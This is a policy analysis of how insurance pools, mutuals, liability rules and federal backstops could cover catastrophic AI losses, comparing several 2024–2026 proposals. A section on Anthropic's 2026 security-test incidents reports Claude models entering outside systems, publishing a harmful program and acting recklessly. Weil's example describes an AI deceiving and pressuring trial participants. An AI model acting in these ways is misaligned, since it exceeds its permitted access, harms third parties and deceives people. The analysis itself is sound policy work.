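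Exclusive liability, like the channelling in many countries' nuclear laws, would let victims sue only the developer, even if one of its customers had misused the model. Trout favours this because developers know the most about their models and can do the most to make them safe, especially as the models act more independently. The drawback is that a reckless customer might escape liability, though Trout and colleagues note in their July 2026 report that under most such regimes the developer could still try to recover its money from that customer.

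Developers would have to insure this liability. Trout expects insurers to combine their capital to offer the cover, as they do for nuclear plants. He also thinks compulsory premiums would correct a "winner's curse", in which the companies that most underestimate the danger lead the race. Even those companies would have to pay premiums before any loss occurred.

The liability cap would be well above what a developer could pay by itself. Trout suggests that raising it far beyond about $200 billion wouldn't make developers more careful and would only discourage them from building models. But victims could collect only what the developer's insurance and assets would cover. If a firm with $60 billion of assets had $300 million of insurance, the amount OpenAI reportedly has, it would be almost $140 billion short of a $200 billion cap.

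In 2025 Trout described his preferred law, which would require only a few developers to carry insurance, each with at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. Insurers couldn't exclude chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, or attacks on infrastructure. Developers couldn't use their own captive insurers to meet the requirement, and the insurer would need a high financial rating.

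Trout contrasts this with a law that makes many AI companies buy about $100 million of cover and allows broad exclusions. He expects insurers to then compete for customers, exclude catastrophes and wait for claims data before working out what to charge. He also expects the largest developers to insure themselves through captives, so no outsider would have a reason to check their safety.

From what insurers told him, Trout guesses that a few of them might sell cover of a few hundred million dollars for 6% to 10% of the limit each year. A $300 million policy would then cost $18 million to $30 million a year. He expects that nobody would sell cover much above $500 million, so a requirement to carry $2 billion of cover could halt frontier development unless someone created a new insurer.

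He would have the government encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to impose a joint underwriting association if they refused. In such an association, regulators make insurers share a risk that none of them wants. The association would probably charge more than a mutual, which returns its surplus to members.

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that any insurer could tell which AI company is safer. Trout agrees that this would be very hard, but replies that an insurer can make cover conditional on particular precautions. Trout adds that charging more for larger operations would at least discourage companies from deploying models too widely. However, a premium based on size gives a developer a reason to grow more slowly but not to make each model safer.

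The $2 billion would also cover only 4% of a $50 billion loss. Trout's law is better suited to creating an institution that studies catastrophic risk than to compensating victims of a large catastrophe.

### Making rivals pay for one another

In 2025, Benjamin Gil Friedman proposed making frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that the responsible firm can't pay. His plan, which he summarized for Lawfare, a website about law and national security, doesn't require a fund. He took the idea from state insurance guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers pay the claims of a failed insurer.

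If a firm with $60 billion of assets caused $200 billion of harm, the other developers would owe the remaining $140 billion. If there were four of them and they paid equal shares, each would owe $35 billion. Friedman would instead make riskier firms pay larger shares.

This arrangement avoids the main fault of a flat pool. The responsible firm still loses everything before anyone else pays, so it has at least as much reason to be careful as it would alone. Its rivals also gain a reason to care about its safety. Friedman suggests in Oxford Law Blogs (2025) that they might monitor one another, or agree to develop and share alignment tools (methods for making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). A tool that makes every firm using it safer would reduce every firm's expected bill.

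But the scheme could spread one company's failure to the rest. A rival with $20 billion of assets would go bankrupt over a $35 billion share, even if it had done nothing wrong, and victims would still not be fully compensated. Friedman responds that this threat would push firms to find cheaper and faster ways to reduce their shared risk than a regulator could. For that to work, firms would have to let competitors see much of their research. Nuclear operators let other companies' staff inspect their plants, but most built them to serve separate regions, whereas AI developers sell to the same customers.

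Trout and colleagues suggest that frontier AI developers form a mutual, a not-for-profit insurer that they would own and use to cover one another's catastrophic losses. This would give them a lasting shared interest in preventing such losses. The mutual could hold reserves, employ inspectors and pay for safety research that each company would prefer to leave to the others. Trout and colleagues expect ordinary insurance for businesses that use AI to come first and serve as a "proving ground" for methods of measuring risk. They leave open whether the law should force developers to join the mutual.

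Two months later, Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist (2026) argued for the mutual as a form of governance in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. In their view, courts are slow and poorly equipped for AI cases. Most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, with no expert investigation of what went wrong. A mutual would review incidents and enforce standards with its members' own money at stake.

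A mutual for frontier developers would have very few members, and a similar flaw could affect several of them at once. Whether members would vote for strict inspections of themselves probably depends on how much they contribute. A member that could lose $5 billion from a rival's accident would have a much stronger reason to insist on a difficult inspection than one that could lose $50 million.

### Pools for businesses that use AI

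In *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, Afroze (2026) proposes separate mutuals, modelled on the shipowners' clubs, for financial services, healthcare and human resources. Each would include the companies that sell AI systems to that sector and the organisations that use them.

Joining would be voluntary at first, then compulsory above certain thresholds. For example, employers that used AI to make more than 10,000 employment decisions a year would have to join, as would vendors whose systems processed more than 100,000 credit applications. Contributions would rise with the number of people affected and fall for members with better safety practices, such as regular bias audits and human oversight.

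Someone harmed by an AI system would claim directly from the pool and wouldn't have to prove fault. The pool would then try to recover the money from any member that had been negligent or broken the pool's rules, much as the US oil spill fund pursues polluters. This would give careless members a reason to improve, provided investigators could establish what had happened.

Afroze also sketches the layers. Suppose a faulty diagnosis system causes $2 billion of harm to patients:

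| Layer | Who pays | Share of a $2 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| First $50 million | Healthcare pool | $50 million |
| $50 million to $500 million | All the sector pools together | $450 million |
| Above $500 million | Reinsurers | $1.5 billion |

The design includes no government backstop. Afroze points out that the shipowners' clubs buy market reinsurance for single claims up to $3.1 billion, and their promises to one another raise the total to about $9 billion. The clubs took more than a century to build up that capacity, and reinsurers can estimate losses at sea from a long record of claims.

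Dividing the pools by sector groups members with similar risks, which should make inspections and pricing easier. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* finds mutuals plausible in sectors where companies face similar AI losses, but warns that membership of a broader reinsurance pool would be hard to define. But a bank, a hospital and an employer may all use products built on the same model. If that model failed, all three pools would have claims at once, and the layer they share would offer little relief. Afroze's plan would therefore work better for a serious mistake in one sector than for a fault in a leading model.

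### Where would taxpayers come in?

In other plans, the government covers losses beyond those the industry covers. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes three tiers. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure rare, extreme losses. Stetler's pool would differ from the nuclear operators' pool, which exists to cover disasters.

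That would expose taxpayers earlier than the nuclear scheme does. Stetler's precedents include federal flood insurance, whose low prices kept people building in dangerous areas. As a safeguard, he would make federal cover depend on criteria that officials could adapt as the technology changed. But the criteria would restrain a developer only if officials were willing to leave it without cover, and they might not be if the government couldn't let a large AI company fail. Stetler also expects the programme to give the government earlier warning of new threats.

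In a September 2026 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, former senior adviser Gregory Allen recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop in stages, starting with a national database of AI incidents. State insurance regulators would then identify which AI losses businesses can no longer insure. Congress would use both to design a scheme in which developers bear losses up to a set amount, the industry pays premiums charged after a loss, and the government covers losses above those layers. The law would define which type of model failure counts, how large the loss must be and which official certifies that it qualifies.

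Allen prefers the nuclear scheme to the terrorism programme, which gives insurers free reinsurance. Both Allen and Trout et al. describe the government as the nuclear scheme's third layer, but the law guarantees no federal money for accidents at large reactors. A real backstop for AI would need such a guarantee.

In the July report, Trout and colleagues give $500 million and about $13 billion as the layers of the nuclear scheme, though the second figure is out of date even for that. They label the proportions of their AI tower as illustrative. Allen's CSIS paper says the report sketches an AI scheme with about $500 million of private retention and an industry pool "in the low tens of billions", but these amounts should not be read as Trout and colleagues' recommendation for AI.

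Abraham and Sharkey predict that AI will prove insurable, which raises the question of whether a backstop is needed at all. Allen replies that if they are right, it would never pay out and so would cost nothing, but a guarantee can change behaviour before anyone claims on it. The terrorism programme, for example, led insurers to spread their risks less widely. Allen's plan to wait for data is sensible for setting prices, but ordinary incidents may reveal little about a catastrophe, which could happen before the database is useful.

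*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* also argues that a federal backstop could absorb the largest losses but faces a political problem, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments and insurers to create one. Trout and colleagues think that waiting for a disaster would be a mistake, because insurers might withdraw all at once, as they did after September 11. They add that a government acting early could ask for something in return, such as security requirements, more disclosure or premiums. It could also share summary scores from classified tests of AI models, which private insurers couldn't produce.

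### A fee for every training run

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposed that the government bear the losses from AI disasters too large for any insurer to cover. Developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join a federal indemnity programme and pay a fee before each training run.

The fee would reflect expected harm. If experts put the chance that a model would cause a $200 billion disaster at 1 in 10,000, that scenario would add $20 million to the model's fee. A government agency would estimate the damage from each disaster, and independent experts and developers would estimate the probabilities in an annual survey.

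Developers would want to make the risk look small, so Trout suggests paying respondents through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. Part of the score for an answer is

ln(actual share who gave it ÷ average share that people predicted)

If 30% of respondents choose an answer and people predicted 15% on average, everyone who chose it scores ln 2, or about 0.69. If 10% choose an answer and people predicted 20%, everyone who chose it scores about −0.69. People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than other people think it is, so each person's best choice is usually to answer honestly, as long as most others do the same.

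A developer might still gain more from a low fee than from a high score. Trout would ignore each developer's answer when calculating that developer's fee, make sure most respondents had no stake in the result, and fine companies for colluding. These precautions could get the experts to answer honestly, but their answers might still all be wrong.

Trout would spend the fees on safety research, with the government adding more to projects that several developers want. Under the formula he recommends, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. The government would add nothing to a $4 million contribution from a single developer. The formula therefore rewards research that would help the whole industry. However, spending the fees leaves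 no reserve for victims, who would depend on the Treasury.

### Pricing disasters without a pool

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) make a more modest proposal that would only collect information. They want the US government to require insurers to estimate each year what they would lose in a hypothetical AI disaster, as the Treasury does for terrorism. The proposal wouldn't create a fund for companies to pay into or victims to collect from.

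The terrorism exercise shows that this is practical. The Treasury has collected data from insurers 11 times, and at least 90% of the relevant insurers respond. Running the whole terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. The method can also handle very large events, since one modelled attack on nuclear power plants produced losses of more than $240 billion.

AI disasters might be much less predictable than bombings or hijackings, and one disaster could set off others around the world. Carpenter and his co-authors accept this but reply that insurers already know how to estimate much of the damage, because the cost of an epidemic or a failed power grid doesn't depend entirely on whether AI caused it. They also point out that people considered terrorism uninsurable in late 2001.

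The AI exercise would need different questions, though. If insurers' current policies excluded AI, their estimated losses could be close to zero even when the public suffered enormous harm. The terrorism exercise also leaves out liability claims, the main thing a pool for AI developers would cover. An AI version would have to estimate the total harm first, then ask how much of it developers might owe and who would pay.

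Carpenter and colleagues' plan fits well with Allen's, because it could provide estimates of catastrophic losses while the incident database collected smaller ones.

### Could rivals cooperate without breaking antitrust law?

Members of a mutual would share information about their models, agree on safety standards and decide what each should contribute. Antitrust law limits such agreements between competitors, so Afroze wants legislators to give AI pools qualified immunity from antitrust claims.

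In the US, the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 already exempts "the business of insurance" from much of federal antitrust law where states regulate it, but not boycotts or coercion. The exemption might cover a mutual's decisions about premiums. It is less likely to cover an agreement among AI companies to delay their models or share research, since a court might not regard that as insurance.

Established developers could use a mutual to keep out a new competitor by refusing to insure it or charging it too much. The risk would be greater if insurance were compulsory and only one mutual sold it. Trout expects his 2025 plan to produce such a monopoly, and considers this an advantage because the insurer would keep the full benefit of its safety work. In his 2024 liability paper, he suggested that governments could regulate premiums. Under Afroze's plan, regulators would approve the contribution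 formulas and investigate members' complaints.

Lawmakers could keep any immunity narrow by letting members share incident reports and set safety conditions for cover, while leaving agreements on product prices and customers illegal. They could also require the mutual to accept every developer that meets published standards and to have its own staff keep each member's technical secrets from the others.

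### Who would gain from these plans?

Several of the authors work for AIUC, a company that audits AI agents against its own safety standard and offers insurance priced according to the results. AIUC raised $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Kvist, an AIUC co-founder, has predicted a $500 billion market for AI agent insurance.

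AIUC employs four of the July report's 37 authors and all three people who wrote the September article on mutuals. A developers' mutual would need people who could test models and price their risks, so AIUC might win work from it. The July report also has authors from insurers, the broker Aon, OpenAI and Anthropic. AI developers could benefit from a liability cap or a federal backstop, and insurers could benefit if the state took the largest losses.

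These interests are a reason to check the proposals' assumptions, but they don't explain where the ideas came from. Trout published his 2024 plans as an independent researcher and says he completed the work for his 2025 article before joining AIUC.

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organisations, sponsored Allen's paper, as CSIS discloses. One of the paper's four recommendations is for government to license these organisations to check AI systems against safety standards. Bri Treece, a Fathom employee, also co-wrote the July report, on which Allen relies. His case for a backstop doesn't depend on Fathom's model, but these ties are a reason for more caution about his claim that such verifiers would fix the insurance market's most fundamental problem.

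The law professor Gabriel Weil criticises that model in AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. He argues that verifiers have no money at stake, whereas compulsory liability insurance would give insurers a financial reason to judge a developer's safety accurately. Allen replies that governments would license the verifiers, that bills in Connecticut and Ohio bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check, and that insurers could still make their own judgments. The licensing and share-ownership rules would prevent some conflicts of interest, but a developer could still choose the verifier it expected to be most lenient.

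### What have governments done?

Allen's survey of laws and bills, which runs to about August 2026, describes no measure in the United States or the European Union that would create a pool for AI catastrophes or require developers to insure against them. Congress has produced more AI proposals since then, so such a bill could be pending as of December.

The American measures that CSIS describes mostly concern audits and reporting:

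- The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026, would make large frontier developers hire a licensed verifier within a year and again every six months.
- Illinois and New York require frontier developers to obtain outside audits. Illinois also requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- Connecticut will license up to five verifiers in a voluntary pilot from July 2027. Courts could consider their findings as evidence.
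- An Ohio bill, still in committee in August, would presume that a verified company wasn't liable for the kinds of harm its verifier had checked.

Reports from Illinois could help insurers estimate routine losses. Ohio's bill could make a pool less useful to victims, because a fund that pays only what developers legally owe would pay nothing when the bill's presumption in developers' favor held. Victims could rebut that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as deliberately misleading the verifier.

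The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have set special liability rules for AI, in 2025. The EU's revised law on defective products now covers software and AI, but it doesn't require AI developers to carry catastrophe insurance. In Britain, someone injured by an AI system must usually prove negligence, but manufacturers are strictly liable for cars in self-driving mode.

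China has gone furthest towards a state-organised reserve, though for a different purpose. On March 2, 2026, four government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology. The guidelines name AI as a priority for specialised insurance and dedicated risk reserves, alongside fields such as quantum technology and nuclear fusion. They also call for a coordinated national reserve system, with pilots around Beijing, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area, which includes Hong Kong and Shenzhen.

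The aim is to help companies adopt new technology faster. The state-controlled insurer PICC already sells policies for claims that AI-generated content has infringed someone's intellectual property or damaged their reputation. CSIS doesn't say how large the reserves will be, who will pay into them or what losses they will cover. The reserves might make it easier to insure ordinary business risks, but there is little sign that the government designed them for a catastrophe caused by a frontier model.

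### How do the proposals compare?

| Proposal | Who pays, in order | Losses covered | Is joining compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's liability plan, 2024 | Developer and its insurer, up to a cap; the state for uninsurable losses | Events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have | Yes, developers must insure |
| Trout's indemnity programme, 2024 | The state, after charging developers a fee per training run | Disasters too large to insure | Yes, above a computing threshold |
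| Trout's narrow mandate, 2025 | A mutual or insurers' association, for about $2 billion or more per developer | Named catastrophes | Yes, for a few developers |
| Stetler, 2025 | Private insurers, an industry pool, then the state | Recurring losses in the pool; tail events for the state | Yes, for the private insurance |
| Friedman in Lawfare, 2025 | The responsible developer until its money runs out, then its rivals | Catastrophic damages | Yes, through shared liability |
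| Afroze, 2026 | A sector pool, all sector pools, then reinsurers | Harm from AI systems in that sector | Eventually, above set thresholds |
| Developers' mutual: Trout and colleagues and Dattani, 2026 | Private insurers and the mutual; the July report adds the state above them | Catastrophes from frontier AI | Left open in the July report |
| Allen for CSIS, 2026 | Private retention, industry premiums after a loss, then the state | Correlated losses from a model failure | Not specified, but compulsory in the nuclear scheme it follows |
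| Carpenter and colleagues, 2026 | Nobody, because insurers only estimate losses | Hypothetical AI disasters | Yes, for insurers |

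## Which AI losses could a pool cover, and what would trigger payment?

A pool could most easily cover damage that investigators can trace to one developer's model, or to one fault that spread from a model to many businesses. Crimes committed with an AI system's help would be harder to cover, and harm from many systems acting on one another would be hardest. In every case the pool needs a trigger, meaning the event, threshold or official decision that makes it pay.

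### What a claims handler would have to establish

The simplest claim arises when a developer is running its own model and the model causes an accident. Suppose the model breaks into a hospital's network during a test, and the hospital has to close for a week. The developer is the obvious defendant, but the hospital could still lose in court. Under US negligence law, the hospital would have to show that the developer neglected a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says this is hard to prove when nobody knows how to build a reliably safe system. Product liability wouldn't help either, because it applies only to products a company sells.

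A fund could pay claims without proof of fault, as the US oil spill fund does. The hospital would have to prove only that the developer's model caused the closure and how much money the hospital lost. Records of the model's actions would usually show the cause, provided the developer had kept them and was required to hand them over.

Criminal misuse is harder to cover. The criminal is liable but may be unknown, abroad or penniless. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil thinks that a developer that had used standard tests and safeguards would probably not be liable under current law if someone got around them to run a huge scam. The claims handler would need evidence that the criminal had used the model and that it had made a difference, since someone who attacked a water company might have succeeded without AI or with another developer's model. A fund could pay without deciding whether the developer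 had been careless. But if it paid whenever a criminal had used AI, it could end up insuring most fraud, so it would need to cover only named catastrophes, as Trout's 2025 plan would.

When one fault spreads through thousands of businesses, the difficulty is the number of claims. Suppose a faulty update to one model costs 5,000 businesses $1 million each. Their contracts probably limit what the developer owes them, and their own customers may sue them. Each loss could come from the model or from the way the business had set it up. Trout and colleagues suggest identifying the cause by running the same prompts on the model without the business's own software, then checking the data and instructions the business had added. They expect few claims to be large enough to justify this work.

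A pool could do most of that work once for all 5,000 businesses. Once experts confirmed the fault, each business would only have to show that it had used the faulty version at the time and lost money as a result. The developer would need to keep a copy of the old version for testing. Nobody would have to prove negligence, but the pool's rules would have to define a fault. In 2025 OpenAI deliberately made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after users complained that it flattered people and reinforced delusions. A pool that covered only accidental defects might refuse claims over a change like that.

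Harm from many interacting systems may leave victims with nobody to sue. Trading agents at several banks might each sell because the others were selling, until prices collapsed, even though every agent worked as its maker intended. According to Weil, if several companies were liable, a victim in most US states could collect the full amount from any one of them, and that company could then pursue the others. But investigators would need matching records from all the companies, including rivals with little reason to cooperate. Trout and colleagues consider it an open question how insurance policies should treat this risk. A fund could pay without finding fault, but it would still have to distinguish an AI failure from an ordinary market crash. An early pool would do better to exclude these losses.

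### Three triggers and their errors

Defining which events qualify is harder for AI than for nuclear power. CSIS notes that reactors are at known sites, while a faulty model can cause losses in thousands of places at once.

A pool could rely on an official's decision, a measured loss or a court's finding, and each can go wrong in both directions.

| Trigger | How it could pay wrongly | How it could wrongly fail to pay |
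|---|---|---|
| Official decision | The government certifies a doubtful event because victims or insurers are pressing for money | The government delays, or doesn't want to blame an important company |
| Measured loss | The total includes losses that AI didn't cause | The total falls just short of the threshold, or the pool treats one event as several |
| Court finding | A judge or jury misunderstands the technical evidence | Victims can't prove the cause, or the parties settle before a ruling |

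An official could act within days, but the US terrorism programme has shown that officials may also leave a well-known attack without a decision.

A loss threshold depends on what counts as one event, so it is less objective than it looks. Suppose a pool pays for losses above $5 billion per event. A faulty model causes $3 billion of losses in March and, after a failed repair, another $4 billion in April. The pool pays $2 billion if these losses count as one event and nothing if they count as two. After September 11, insurers disputed whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two, with billions of dollars at stake. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies specify what unites a series of losses, such as whether similar errors from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

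Courts examine evidence more thoroughly than an official who must decide quickly, but they take years, and many victims can't wait that long. A pool could make partial payments once independent loss estimates passed a threshold and a technical panel had found that a model probably caused the damage. Courts would decide on fault later, when the pool tried to recover its money. The pool would sometimes pay for an event that turned out not to qualify, but victims would get help while they still needed it.

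### How one exclusion delayed Merck's claim

On June 27, 2017, malicious software called NotPetya entered the network of the American drug company Merck through a Ukrainian accounting program. It infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in the end. The resulting insurance dispute was worth about $1.4 billion, and Merck did not settle the last of its claims until six and a half years after the attack.

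Merck had 26 property policies that covered all risks unless an exclusion applied, with total limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. The policies expressly covered damage to data and software but excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. The insurers' consultants concluded that people working for Russia had very likely launched the attack, and most of the insurers refused to pay.

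Merck reported its loss in July 2017. The insurers raised the war exclusion in March 2018, Merck sued that August, and a trial judge ruled in its favour in December 2021. Three judges of the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, agreed in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023) that the exclusion required military action. More than 30 insurers were involved at the start, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). Eight were left by the time of the appeal, with $699 million of cover still in dispute. They settled with Merck on confidential terms in January 2024, the day before the state's highest court was due to hear the case.

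Merck and its insurers disagreed about who had released NotPetya and what "hostile" meant in the policy exclusion. Nobody seriously disputed that the malware had damaged Merck's computers. The courts never decided who had released it, because they found that the exclusion didn't apply either way. The appeal judges also declined to say which other cyberattacks the exclusion might cover, so the next company with a similar claim had only limited guidance.

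The burden of proof helped Merck. In New Jersey a policyholder must show that a loss falls within the policy, but the insurer must prove that an exclusion applies, and courts interpret exclusions narrowly. If the policies had covered only attacks by private criminals, Merck might have had to prove that Russia was not responsible. People drafting an AI pool's rules will likewise have to decide whether each condition belongs in the trigger or in an exclusion.

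Mismatched definitions could also leave a victim without cover. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying AI model, and a pool might be set up to cover those losses. But if a business's insurer blamed the model and the pool blamed the way the business had set it up, neither would pay. The insurer and the pool would need the same definition of a model failure and preferably the same investigator.

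### Would a pool have acted on the 2026 security tests?

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered outside organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three on July 30. It gives no figure for losses. The most serious effect it identified was access to a database containing several hundred rows of company data. In another incident, 15 outside systems ran a harmful program that a model had published.

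A pool designed for catastrophes would have paid nothing. The known damage was far below a threshold in the billions, and no official would have had much reason to declare a catastrophe. A court could have ordered payment only if one of the organisations had sued. Paying nothing would have been right, because the developer could afford to compensate the victims itself.

The rules would still have been hard to apply to these incidents if the losses had been large. The testing company Irregular had built all the exercises, and both it and Anthropic missed the misconfiguration. A victim might have had a claim against either, unless the law channelled all liability to the developer. The incidents happened months apart but shared a cause, so the pool and its members could have argued over whether they were one event or four.

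Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models to behave as intended. In September it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and said it should not have relied so heavily on what they had written about their own beliefs. If a pool had covered equipment failures but not misbehaviour by a model, a claim that looked valid in July could have failed six weeks later. The episode also suggests that a model's records are better evidence of what it did than of why it did it.

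A pool would have been more useful as an investigator. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by late July hadn't noticed the intrusions, so they couldn't have reported them. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed the fourth incident, which Anthropic found while gathering records for the evaluation group METR. METR has since agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks, with access to records and staff. That is a good arrangement, but it depended on Anthropic's consent. A pool could make similar access a condition of membership.

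The threshold for an investigation would have to be far lower than the one for payment. Trout's 2024 plan would have covered events that could easily have caused a catastrophe, though experts might disagree about whether these incidents qualify. A simpler rule would require developers to report any unauthorised entry into an outsider's systems. The rule shouldn't depend on how the model got online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that a Claude model also took unauthorised actions in a UK government test where testers had deliberately given it internet access.

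### Models and firms outside the pool

Some developers would never pay into a pool. Open-weight models are a particular problem because anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. The developer can't recall the copies and may have no record of what they do. Weil thinks the developer could plausibly be liable for harm even if someone had modified the model somewhat, but proving which model caused the harm could be difficult. He also notes that a developer can increase the danger by publishing information that helps competitors catch up and leads everyone to rush. If a competitor's model then caused an accident, nobody could realistically sue the developer that published the information.

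Foreign developers are also hard to charge. Even if a US court ordered one to pay for harm in the United States, victims might collect nothing from a developer without substantial assets there. Weil suggests treaties in which countries agree to enforce each other's judgments. Negotiating them could take years, and a country that wanted to protect its AI industry might refuse to sign.

A pool would therefore have to decide whether to pay for harm that non-members cause. The international oil funds pay for spills from uninsured ships, at their contributors' expense. Suppose an AI pool expected $100 million a year in claims from its members' models, and those models caused 70% of all the harm it might cover. Covering the rest would raise the yearly cost to about $143 million. Members would pay 43% more to cover harm they couldn't prevent, which would give developers another reason to stay out.

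If the pool covered only members' models, victims might have to wait months for investigators to identify the model before learning whether their losses were covered. It would be better to pay all victims on the same terms and then bill any non-member whose model caused the loss. Members shouldn't bear any amount the non-member fails to pay, because they can't reduce it by being more careful themselves.

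### Losses that no fund could pay

No fund can compensate anyone for human extinction, because no one would be left to receive the money. Trout acknowledges that governments couldn't pay for an existential disaster either. Less extreme disasters could also prevent payment by stopping courts and banks from working.

A pool also couldn't cover losses as large as a country's annual output. The US oil spill fund's $10 billion would cover 0.05% of a $20 trillion loss, which is roughly what COVID-19 cost the United States. A much larger reserve wouldn't solve the problem, because a fund can move money from people who still have some to people who have lost theirs, but it can't replace goods and services that a whole economy has stopped producing. The fund's investments would probably lose value in the same disaster, and some of its members might go bankrupt. A financial scheme can help with losses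 this large only by making them less likely.

### Weil's plan to charge for disasters that didn't happen

Weil wants courts to charge developers for uninsurable risks before a catastrophe occurs. When a smaller accident revealed such a risk, the court would add punitive damages to the victim's ordinary compensation. In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a drug trial, and the system deceives and pressures people into taking part. Some suffer serious side effects and sue. The company would pay for their injuries and for the risk that a system that deceives people might have done something far worse. The court would assess how large that risk should have appeared when the company decided to use the system.

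The sums depend on how often such near misses happen. Suppose there are *w* near misses that victims can sue over for every uninsurable catastrophe, and the catastrophe would do harm *H*. For developers to bear the full expected cost, the punitive damages in each case must be

D = H / w

Weil said in 2024 that liability policies tended to top out at around $10 billion. If each life is worth $10 million, roughly the figure US regulators use, a catastrophe that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm. If there were 1,000 near misses for each such catastrophe, punitive damages would be $10 billion a case, which insurance might just cover, but if there were only ten, they would be $1 trillion. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people, there would have to be eight million near misses for each one to keep damages to $10 billion a case. Weil accepts that his plan would do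 too little about the most extreme risks if near misses were rare, and that other policies might then be needed.

The legal obstacles are considerable. US courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far they can exceed ordinary compensation. Weil doesn't expect courts to change this on their own. Shavell and fellow economist Mitchell Polinsky made a related argument for punitive damages decades ago, and courts didn't follow it. State legislatures could remove the recklessness requirement, but the constitutional limit might still apply.

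Trout also objects that accidents that reveal a larger danger may be hard to identify, and that juries' estimates of that danger could vary wildly. He suspects developers would find it safer to spend money on lawyers than on safety research. Weil replies that juries can be inaccurate as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect.

That reply works only if developers can pay the largest awards. Suppose the correct damages are $10 billion a case, but juries award nothing in nine cases and $100 billion in the tenth. The average award is correct, but a firm with $60 billion of assets could pay at most $6 billion a case on average, or 60% of the intended penalty.

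Developers might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have occurred if the test systems had been properly cut off from the internet. Better isolation is worth having, but it wouldn't make a model act less recklessly. Weil concedes this problem, and *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* proposes a partial answer, in which courts would award more damages when preventing that kind of accident would also make a catastrophe less likely. Courts would need to understand the accident's cause well to do this, but Anthropic's own account of its incidents changed within weeks.

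Weil would combine punitive damages with strict liability, treating frontier AI like blasting with dynamite, so that victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off, if it raised their own cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety was worth. Others, including Markus Anderljung, a co-author of the July report, see liability mainly as a way to fill the gap until governments regulate frontier AI. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, and argues elsewhere that developers are better placed than regulators to work out which precautions are needed.

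Weil also rejects a nuclear-style liability cap for AI, because he thinks a cap makes sense only if the main aim is to compensate victims. A pool could still work alongside his plan if it paid victims' ordinary compensation and the developer paid the punitive damages itself. If the pool paid both, careful members would share the penalty for a careless one. Punitive damages usually go to the person who sued, so they wouldn't build up a reserve for a later catastrophe unless lawmakers directed part of each award to the pool.

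## How large could an AI industry pool be, and what would be left to the state?

At their present size, frontier developers could probably raise between $15 billion and $50 billion for a single AI catastrophe. That would pay for most or all of a $20 billion loss and up to half of a $100 billion loss, but at most 5% of a $1 trillion loss. The responsible developer might cover part of the rest from its own money, and victims and taxpayers would bear what remained.

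### What could the members pay?

Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion a month later (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). AI revenue is harder to separate from the companies' other revenue for Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. The estimates below assume that these three add $69 billion, which brings the total to a round $200 billion.

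A levy of 1% would then raise $2 billion a year. Over ten years, that would come to $20 billion if revenue stayed flat, or about $52 billion if it grew by 20% a year. Recent growth is little guide to which is more likely. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier, but OpenAI's annualized revenue didn't grow between the end of September and the end of November.

The levy would be affordable. It would have cost Anthropic $170 million in the third quarter. The company spent $5 billion on computing power under short-term contracts that quarter, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

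Alternatively, the pool could charge a retrospective premium, which members owe only after a catastrophe. If each member immediately owed three months' revenue, the pool could call on $50 billion, including about $20 billion from Anthropic and $12.5 billion from OpenAI. Nuclear operators commit a larger share of their revenue but pay it more slowly. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 a megawatt-hour earns roughly $315 million a year, so the full premium of $158 million is about six months' revenue, but its owner never has to pay more than about 8% of annual revenue in any one year. On the same terms, members of an AI pool would owe $100 billion in total but pay only $16 billion in the first year.

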